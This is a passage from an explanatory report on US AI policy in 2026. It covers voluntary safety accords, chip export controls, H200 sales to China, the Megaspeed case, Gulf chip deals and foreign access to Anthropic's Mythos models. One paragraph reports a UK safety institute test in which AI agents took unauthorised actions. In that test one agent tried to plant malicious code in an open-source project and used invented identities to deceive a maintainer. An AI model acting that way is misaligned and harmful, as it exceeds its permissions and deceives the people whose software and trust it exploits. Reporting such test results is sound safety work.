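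The accord has none of these safeguards. Two companies could hire auditors who use different tests, and both could announce that they had passed. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the financial model, because the government would license the private verifiers who check the largest developers.

Kupor's claim is therefore only partly true. Securities law can punish a company that lies to investors about an audit, but it cannot make the company commission a rigorous one or act on the results. Consumer protection law may be at least as useful, because the FTC can act against deceptive promises to customers without showing that a share price fell. Enforcing either law would depend on agencies whose leaders the president appoints, or on private lawsuits brought after the harm.

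### What happened to the 2023 commitments

The Biden administration made a similar agreement with the industry. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined in September. The companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, protect their model weights and report publicly on what their models could do.

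Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 agreement but not the 2026 accord. The 2023 agreement also called for more openness, since the companies promised public reports. The 2026 accord is more specific about who inside a company must check its safety work, and it now has deadlines.

According to a White House fact sheet kept by Longterm Wiki, Biden's officials presented the commitments as a stopgap until formal regulation, including an executive order they were already preparing. That order, Executive Order 14110, made some of the voluntary testing legally required.

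The duty ended when Trump revoked the order, but the companies' promises did not formally end with it.

Trump has left open making the new accord law, but he opposed federal legislation when he signed it. Around the same time, Senator Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's bill to require government access to models before release. In 2023 the companies had reason to expect binding rules within months, which gave them an incentive to prepare. The signers of the 2026 accord have less reason to expect binding rules from this administration, although the Democrats who take control of Congress in January may try to write some.

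## Advanced chips and the programme to sell American AI abroad

The accord depends on companies keeping their promises. The US government has more control over the chips that those companies and their foreign rivals need. Since January 2025 it has used export licences both to keep the best chips from China and to influence which other countries can buy them in bulk.

### Why chips decide who can train or host a model

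Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips that work together for months. One of Nvidia's H200 chips can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At that speed, 29,000 H200s would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws. A company with 760 H200s would need about ten years.

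Hosting a model takes fewer chips than training one, but the weights still have to fit in the chips' memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least eight chips, and a popular service runs many copies at once. Users of open-weight models need this hardware too.

Nvidia dominates the market for these chips, according to Huamani and Madhani's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, but American export rules cover AI chips made abroad because the chips depend on American technology. The US government can therefore control shipments that never pass through the United States.

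### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Earlier controls had focused on China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but exempted or capped sales according to the buyer's country.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment under the rule | After May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
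| Closest allies | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost no limits on companies based there | Little change |
| Most of the world | About 120 countries, including India, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | A cap for each country, with exceptions | No caps; some countries, including the Gulf states, still needed licences under older rules |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and others | Sales effectively barred | Still barred from the most advanced chips |

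BIS measured the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 and the older H100, which has less memory, both do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so each has a TPP of about 15,800. Each country in the middle tier could import up to 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

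Buyers could get chips beyond the cap in several ways. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year did not count towards it. A government could double its country's cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for allowances of up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. Large American cloud companies could also build in the middle tier, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

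The rule's control on closed-weight models was new, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) notes. Developers needed a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the recipient was a company based in one of the closest US allies. BIS exempted closed models trained with less computing power than the largest open model, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a stronger one.

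This control concerned where a company could store the file and the risk that someone would steal it. It did not stop foreign customers from asking a hosted model questions. The Commerce Department restricted that kind of access when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026.

### Why the rule took 18 months to repeal

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Companies did not have to comply until two days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, so the caps never restricted a shipment. Just Security quotes the department as saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation".

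The middle tier gained most from this decision. Companies in India, Poland, Singapore and Malaysia could again buy advanced chips without a licence or a national limit, but Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still needed licences under controls dating from 2023. The caps no longer applied to them, but American officials could still decide how many chips each country received and what to ask for in return.

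The rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it in a new regulation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that, until then, companies had been unsure which parts still applied. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rules on foreign-made chips and an exception that helps chip manufacturers.

BIS also repealed the control on model weights, five months after the government tried to restrict two frontier models by letter. No general rule now lists frontier model weights as a controlled item, so the government will have to write a new rule or send another letter if it wants to control them again.

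### Chip sales to China

The United States has barred China from buying its most advanced AI chips since 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits, including the H20. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration banned the H20, allowed it again, and then allowed the much stronger H200.

| Date | Chip | What changed | Government's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
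| April 2025 | H20 | Commerce told Nvidia that it needed a licence | None | Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion |
| July–August 2025 | H20 and AMD's MI308 | The administration agreed to grant licences | 15% of revenue from China | Beijing discouraged purchases, and few followed |
| December 2025 | H200 | Trump said he would allow sales to approved customers | 25% | No immediate shipments |
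| January 2026 | H200 | BIS began to review applications case by case | 25% tariff | Very few deliveries before August |
| August 2026 | H200 | First deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent | 25% tariff | $2.4 billion in sales in the quarter to 25 October |
| November 2026 | H200 | Nvidia stopped shipping | – | No further sales in its forecast |

The 15% deal was legally weak because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, the administration instead used a 25% import tariff, which it collects when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China. BIS also required an independent American laboratory to test the chips before they went on to China, and limited each chip's sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers.

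US approval led to few sales at first. Washington had approved more buyers by July 2026, but deliveries remained negligible, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Beijing was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia forecast no data-centre revenue from China even after the first shipments.

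Sales then exceeded that forecast. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter ending 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full price, the government collected about $600 million.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The licensing policy had not changed. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips.

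Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would be $4,000 per chip, when an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may not have recorded most of those sales as revenue, or the estimate may be too high. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so if the estimate is right, the chips are already past the point where American controls work best and need only Beijing's approval to reach mainland data centres.

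### Megaspeed

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country, because BIS did not treat remote use as an export. A data centre in Malaysia could serve a Chinese AI lab as long as the chips stayed in Malaysia.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, sold this kind of access from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect that it also sent Nvidia chips on to China, which would be illegal. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

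*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. BIS inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, one of its top executives, but did not put it on the Entity List, the department's blacklist of foreign buyers.

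The case became a political crisis in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspected of spying for China. She had reportedly helped to arrange $12 billion in deals between the two companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the failure to blacklist Megaspeed, saying that "Commerce had the pen". Trump defended Lutnick, who he said was being careful not to upset China.

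On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. They now need a licence for anything covered by American export rules, and officials will normally refuse it. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips but did not say any had done so.

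Some supporters of tighter controls thought the listing was badly written because it lacked a footnote that BIS usually includes to show that a ban covers foreign-made goods containing American technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would block chip sales to Megaspeed at all. BIS replied that the footnote was unnecessary because its rules on advanced chips already apply worldwide.

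Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang the same day. Trump had called for his return and told CNBC that "my intervention was very important". Congressional committees are still investigating.

### The rule of November 2026

A week before the listing, BIS released a 132-page rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip ban by renting chips. It took effect on 19 November, before the public had a chance to comment, because BIS issued it as an interim final rule.

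The rule requires a licence for chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an arms embargo. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China, so setting up a subsidiary in Singapore does not avoid the rule. The rule regulates the shipment of a physical product and does not redefine remote use as an export, which gives it a safer legal basis than the one the government used to restrict hosted models in June.

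BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s. Building a frontier model takes far more computing power than that, so the rule will also cover ordinary commercial rentals. An operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between sites, because BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share resources and work as one system.

The rule also applies if a data centre operator changes its customers after receiving the chips. For example, a Thai operator that bought 5,000 H200s to serve local banks would need a licence before renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese lab. Operators that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

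Under a further restriction, almost all buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence, whoever their customers are, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent to these countries will end up elsewhere. American-owned companies are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, which suits a policy of promoting American companies but may annoy the host government.

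The scandal at Nvidia probably explains the rule's timing better than it explains the rule's contents. The law firm Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, and the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced that bill in 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not normally announce that others wrote their regulations, and the wording suggests that Lutnick's department had resisted the rule or wanted to avoid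 blame for it.

Enforcement will depend on what sellers and data centres know about their customers. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes a requirement for "robust due diligence", including checks on indirect ownership. A customer that hides its Chinese owner behind several companies could pass those checks. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS made contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, so operators could face questions about business they thought was allowed.

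### Executive Order 14320 and the exports programme

BIS restricts who can have American chips, while another part of the Commerce Department is supposed to find more customers for them. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which established the American AI Exports Program. Its stated aim, reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, is for other countries to adopt American AI technologies, standards and "governance models".

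The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a country needs to use AI:

- chips, servers, data-centre storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and the systems around them
- applications for particular uses, such as health care, education or farming

Groups of companies propose the packages. Each group must name the countries it wants to sell to, say who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help it wants. The Commerce Secretary chooses among the proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office.

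The order gives groups that win "priority" status better access to existing help, but created no new fund. This help includes loans and guarantees from the Export-Import Bank, investment and political risk insurance from the International Development Finance Corporation, and feasibility studies from the Trade and Development Agency. It could matter most in poorer countries, where private lenders may not want to finance a data centre, and less to rich customers such as the Gulf states, which need export licences more than loans.

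The Commerce Department launched the programme in October 2025 by asking the public how it should work. Companies whose package has priority status must still find a buyer and obtain export licences, because the order exempts nobody from the controls. Since November 2026, a group led by a local company in Indonesia or Brazil has needed a licence for chips that it could previously have imported without one.

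A full-stack package also makes the buyer depend on more than one American decision. Chips keep working after delivery, but access to a hosted model can end suddenly, as it did for Anthropic's foreign customers in June. A government that wants the benefits of the package without that risk could ask for open-weight models, or for a contract that lets it replace the model and keep the hardware.

### The Gulf agreements

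The largest foreign AI deals of Trump's second term came before the exports programme. During his visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building there. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, announced its own deal with Nvidia the same week.

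| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips discussed in May 2025 | Up to 500,000 a year | 18,000 GB300s at first, and several hundred thousand over five years |
| Licences announced by November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent for G42; the equivalent of 60,400 A100s for Microsoft | Up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent for Humain |
| Planned capacity | 5 gigawatts, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 | Up to 500 megawatts with Nvidia |

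The figure of 500,000 chips a year was far above the standard cap in January's Diffusion Rule, which would have allowed the Emirates about 50,000 H100s over three years, though trusted companies could have applied for more. The Trump administration replaced the rule's published formula with negotiation, which let it ask for things that no general rule could have demanded, including an Emirati promise to pay for American data centres at least as large as those in the Emirates. The Emirates also agreed to bring their security rules closer to those of the United States, to prevent chips from reaching China.

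Licences came more slowly than the announcements suggested. The first ones after the visit went to American companies operating in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements. It approved 35,000 chips for G42, about a third of what the company stood to receive each year under the preliminary agreement.

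The 35,000 GB300s would also fill only a small part of the campus. Each uses roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server around it, so together they would draw about 70 megawatts. That is about a third of the first phase's capacity and less than 2% of the planned 5 gigawatts. Reaching full capacity would take many more licences, which gives Washington repeated chances to check that the Emirates is keeping its promises.

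Installed capacity is smaller than what has been promised or licensed. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates under licences from the Biden years. The A100, a chip from 2020, has about a third of the H100's processing performance, so this was comparable to fewer than 7,000 H100s. Counting in A100s can make a project sound several times larger than counting in GB300s.

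The deals show both sides of the wider dispute. American companies will run much of the Abu Dhabi campus, and the Emirates has no chip industry that could replace Nvidia. But the Emirates also has close commercial ties to China, and American inspectors can work there only with the Emirati government's consent. Under the November rule, a Gulf data centre will need Washington's permission to rent more than about 760 H200s to Chinese companies.

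### Dependence or diffusion

Supporters of wide sales argue that they make other countries depend on American technology. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's own tools, and moving that software to another chip takes time and money. A country that starts with American chips is therefore likely to buy the next generation too. The sales pay for American research, and the threat of withholding future chips gives Washington influence. If American companies stay away, their customers will buy from Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei, which can use the revenue to catch up. Jensen Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

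Opponents of chip sales to China want to deny Chinese labs computing power while the United States is ahead. They point out that a chip keeps working for years after the sale, whatever happens to relations between the two countries. A Chinese company can use H200s to train a model now and switch to Huawei chips later. Sales to other countries carry a related risk, because a hidden customer can use a chip in a foreign data centre, or the chip can be moved elsewhere.

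The argument that selling chips makes buyers dependent on the United States is hardest to apply to China. The Chinese government understands this argument as well as the US government does, and it held back imports to avoid dependence even though Chinese companies wanted more computing power. A country that limits its purchases while building its own industry gets useful chips without giving the seller much influence. Nvidia's lost revenue is a commercial reason to sell to China rather than a security one.

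The argument is stronger for countries with no realistic plan to make advanced chips. There the main objection is that Washington may lose track of the hardware, and the Megaspeed case supports that concern. Nvidia cut the company off in June 2025, but BIS took another 17 months to blacklist it. Licences with reporting conditions, like those for G42 and Humain, address this problem better than unrestricted sales, if BIS has enough inspectors to check the reports.

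Renting chips to Chinese labs through a supervised provider would leave the United States with more control than selling them. If a Chinese lab rents chips in Malaysia from an American company, Washington can order the company to cut it off, whereas a lab that buys H200s under licence keeps them. The administration has nevertheless made renting harder while leaving direct sales open to case-by-case approval.

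Congress may settle part of the dispute this year. Leaders of both parties support adding several export-control bills to the annual defence bill, with backing from OpenAI and other developers. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales to China much as it reviews arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require chips to have a way of verifying their location, so that BIS would not have to wait for an inspection to learn that a shipment had moved.

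## Which governments and companies abroad get American models

A foreign government that buys Nvidia chips still needs a model to run on them. Its access to the strongest American models depends on the developer's continued permission and, since June 2026, on the US government not blocking it.

### How far other countries depend on American AI

Five of the seven frontier models on Sexton's list for May 2026 were American. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model trailed the best publicly available closed models, which are American, by about three months. Few countries other than the US and China have a developer near that level. In June, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya judged in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that no British model could compete with Fable 5 or Mythos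 5 and that the gap would not close quickly.

The United States has a larger lead in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the country hosted about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in its dataset, against 15% for China. These shares are rough, because the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total and is now more than a year old. They also count machines by location, so the US share leaves out the data centres that American companies run abroad.

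American companies dominate cloud services too. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in July 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers about 15%. A European company can therefore depend on American suppliers for both the model and the servers its own software runs on. Moving its software to a European host would end only its dependence on American servers for that software, because the developer of a closed model decides where the model runs.

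### Three reasons for going without a model

A customer abroad may lack access to an American model because the US government has intervened, the developer has chosen not to supply it, local law prevents its use, or the price is too high.

The clearest case of government intervention is the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which barred all foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials have also intervened successfully through requests, as they did with GPT-5.6 later that month.

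Developers' own rules shut out far more people. OpenAI began blocking traffic from China to its API in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic, which already refused to sell in China, extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore can therefore lose access while other companies there keep it.

Developers also limit who gets a new model first. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was worse than Mythos Preview at finding software flaws, to thousands of vetted defenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Both companies were subject to the same American law, so the difference in access reflects their own judgement of the risk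 and their models' different strengths.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause applies to Americans as well as foreigners. If Anthropic still gives new models to selected organisations in the meantime, being selected will matter more to a foreign company than it did before.

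Local law has occasionally cut off a country's access. After Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Price also limits access, though less visibly, since a small firm in a poorer country may be allowed to use a model but unable to afford it. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic included it in several subscription plans only until 7 July and then charged for it through usage credits.

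A foreign government's options depend on why a model is unavailable in its country. It can lobby Washington over a US order or change its own law, but it has little influence over a company that decides the country is too risky or too small a market. The reason can also be hard to identify, because a developer that wants to stay on good terms with the administration may withhold a model without being ordered to.

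### Who had Mythos before the shutdown

Access to the Mythos models outside the United States went through several stages in 2026.

| Date | Organisations | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | UK AI Security Institute | Tested Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| April | British banks | Anthropic planned to admit them within a week | Anthropic |
| Late April | About 70 more organisations | The White House opposed their admission | White House and Anthropic |
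| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Anthropic announced their admission, subject to security requirements | Anthropic, after working with US officials |
| 12 June | All foreign organisations | Lost the right to use Mythos 5 without a licence | Commerce Department |
| 26 June | More than 100 US organisations | Regained Mythos 5 | Commerce Department |
| 1 September | UK AI Security Institute | Did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Anthropic, for disputed reasons |
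| 10 September | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Had begun testing Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after talks with Brussels |

Britain was the first foreign country to get access to Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier frontier models. It was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Axios reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the institute. On 16 April, Pip White, Anthropic's head for northern Europe, said British financial institutions would get the model within the next week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

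Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of around 120, and White House officials objected on security grounds. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use of the model, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional organisations with the government, as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

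A month later Anthropic announced an even larger expansion, adding 150 organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why Anthropic chose them. Many maintain software that other organisations and governments use, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The group also included many organisations in power, water, health care, communications and hardware, which the first group had barely covered.

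Anthropic did not publish the full list of organizations it admitted. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026), citing the Financial Times, names NATO, ENISA and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix among them. Most of the countries it lists are close American allies, such as Canada, Australia, Germany and Japan, but it also lists Switzerland and India. Organizations announced as admitted did not always have working access, since ENISA did not start testing until September.

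### What foreign users lost in June

Ordinary customers had no access to Fable 5 for 18 days, from the night of 12 June until 1 July. Anthropic described it as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but gave no breakdown by country. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a company could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 if its software allowed. Fable 5 had been available for only three days when access stopped, so most businesses had had little time to come to rely on it. Legion LegalTech, the American firm that sued, said it had come to rely on it.

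Security teams had more to lose from the order. Before it, foreign organisations in health care, communications, power and water had been able to scan their systems with Mythos, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*, a Reuters-based story. Axios wrote that removing the two models had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities. Lutnick's order made no exception for allied governments, so NATO, ENISA and Britain's testers would have needed a licence to use Mythos 5.

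The order treated foreign employees of American companies as the problem, although everyone else lost access too. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that such a blunt restriction could "fracture teams" and encourage less transparent workarounds. For instance, a developer who loses an approved tool might paste company code into a personal account with another AI service. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes her and reports that more than 100 executives had by then signed the industry's letter against the ban.

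Foreign governments raised the matter at the G7 summit, where leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the strongest American models. But when Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June, only American organisations benefited, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Anthropic said these organisations "operate and defend critical infrastructure", as quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

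### The slow return of Mythos 5

Even after the export controls ended, only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 at first, Enterprise AI World reported. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it by August.

ENISA waited longer for access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the European Commission around the end of May that the agency could join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU body with access. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA had gained access that month.

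The export controls were in force for only 18 days of the roughly 100-day delay. The EU had been negotiating access, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), and Anthropic was coordinating with American officials on new partners. Either process could explain the rest of the delay. By the time ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5, Anthropic had already released its successor, Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not have.

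### Why British testers lost early access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute. According to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist.

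Anthropic gave no public reason, but two are plausible. The first is pressure from Washington. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes Anthropic's decision to a White House order to stop sharing models with British officials. But the first reports of such a request appeared on 24 September, more than three weeks after the release. The request may have been made before it was reported.

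The second possible reason is the institute's own testing. In August it described experiments in which it had deliberately given AI agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic afterwards paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring. That would explain caution about British tests, but not why American organisations still got the model.

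On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the models from British testers until American authorities had examined them, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), which cites Politico. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

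On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and that developers could again give the institute early access without defying the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and says the decision covers Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration could withdraw Britain's access again as informally as it did in September.

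### Does the secret framework limit sharing with allies?

The question was still open in October, as Conner noted, but a senior American official had told Politico in September that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This suggests a standing rule, whether or not it appears in the framework. Such a rule would also fit Executive Order 14409, which places the government's review before the trusted-partner stage. If officials count a foreign testing institute as a trusted partner, it would get access only after that review.

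Events in early September make the official's account harder to accept as it stands. A British government spokesperson said the AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Either American officials had finished their review by then or they had made an exception. The October reversal shows that the administration can permit sharing with Britain, but it doesn't show whether the same permission extends to Japan, Germany or the EU.

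Because the list of cleared partners is also confidential, an allied agency that hears nothing may not know whether Washington refused it, the lab never proposed it, or the two are still discussing it, and so may not know whom to lobby.

### What an enterprise buyer can do

Foreign companies cannot prevent another order like the one in June, but they can reduce the damage. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* that customer service managers and other technology buyers began to ask about continuity of service as well as performance.

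Mishcon de Reya warns that most AI suppliers reserve a broad right in their contracts to suspend service to comply with regulation, so a customer may have no claim for its losses. A large buyer could negotiate a refund for unused service, the right to leave after a set number of days, and a named substitute model. A smaller buyer will usually have to accept standard terms and plan for losing the service. Banks, hospitals and infrastructure companies in Britain also have to satisfy regulators that they can withstand the failure of a supplier.

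Buying through a cloud provider can make an interruption longer. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July but was still working to return it to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform.

The company then has to find out where it uses the model, which can be difficult. Suppose a Dutch insurer's automated claims system sends each file to "the latest Claude model". When Anthropic releases a new model, the system may switch to it without any employee deciding to. If the US government restricts that model a week later, the system stops processing claims. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, and to ask vendors whether their products pass requests to a restricted model through another platform. The insurer could avoid this failure by specifying a fixed model version and testing each new one before adopting it.

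Agents add another difficulty because they can call other software, which may in turn call a controlled model for someone who has never opened an Anthropic account. If an American bank's engineer in Mumbai gives a task to an agent running in Ohio, the request may reach Anthropic from an American server even though a foreign national will read the answer. If a future order exempted American users, the bank would have to trace such chains and block the engineer, or redirect the work to a model without access restrictions. Greenberg Traurig also recommends that companies record when they suspended access and what they used instead, in case officials later ask about compliance.

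An American employer with foreign staff has to decide whether everyone on a team should use the same tools. Giving citizens the restricted model and their colleagues an older one may be lawful, but it makes shared work awkward because those on the older model cannot reproduce what the others have done. Some companies will find it simpler to keep the whole team on the older model, in which case their American staff lose access to the restricted one too.

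A second supplier offers more protection at a higher price. The buyer pays for testing, security checks and data protection reviews twice, and instructions written for one model often work less well on another. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the likely loss. Suppose an outage costs the insurer €20,000 a day and lasts 18 days, as in June, for a total of €360,000. If a second supplier costs €90,000 a year and would prevent the whole loss, it pays for itself when the insurer expects such an outage at least once every four years.

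The calculation changes if the insurer can fall back on an older model from the same company. If Claude Opus 4.8 prevented three-quarters of the loss, only €90,000 of it would remain, and the second supplier would be worth its cost only if an outage happened every year. Many buyers should therefore test an older model first. An older model was enough in June because Lutnick restricted only two of Anthropic's models, but it would not help if an order covered all of a company's models.

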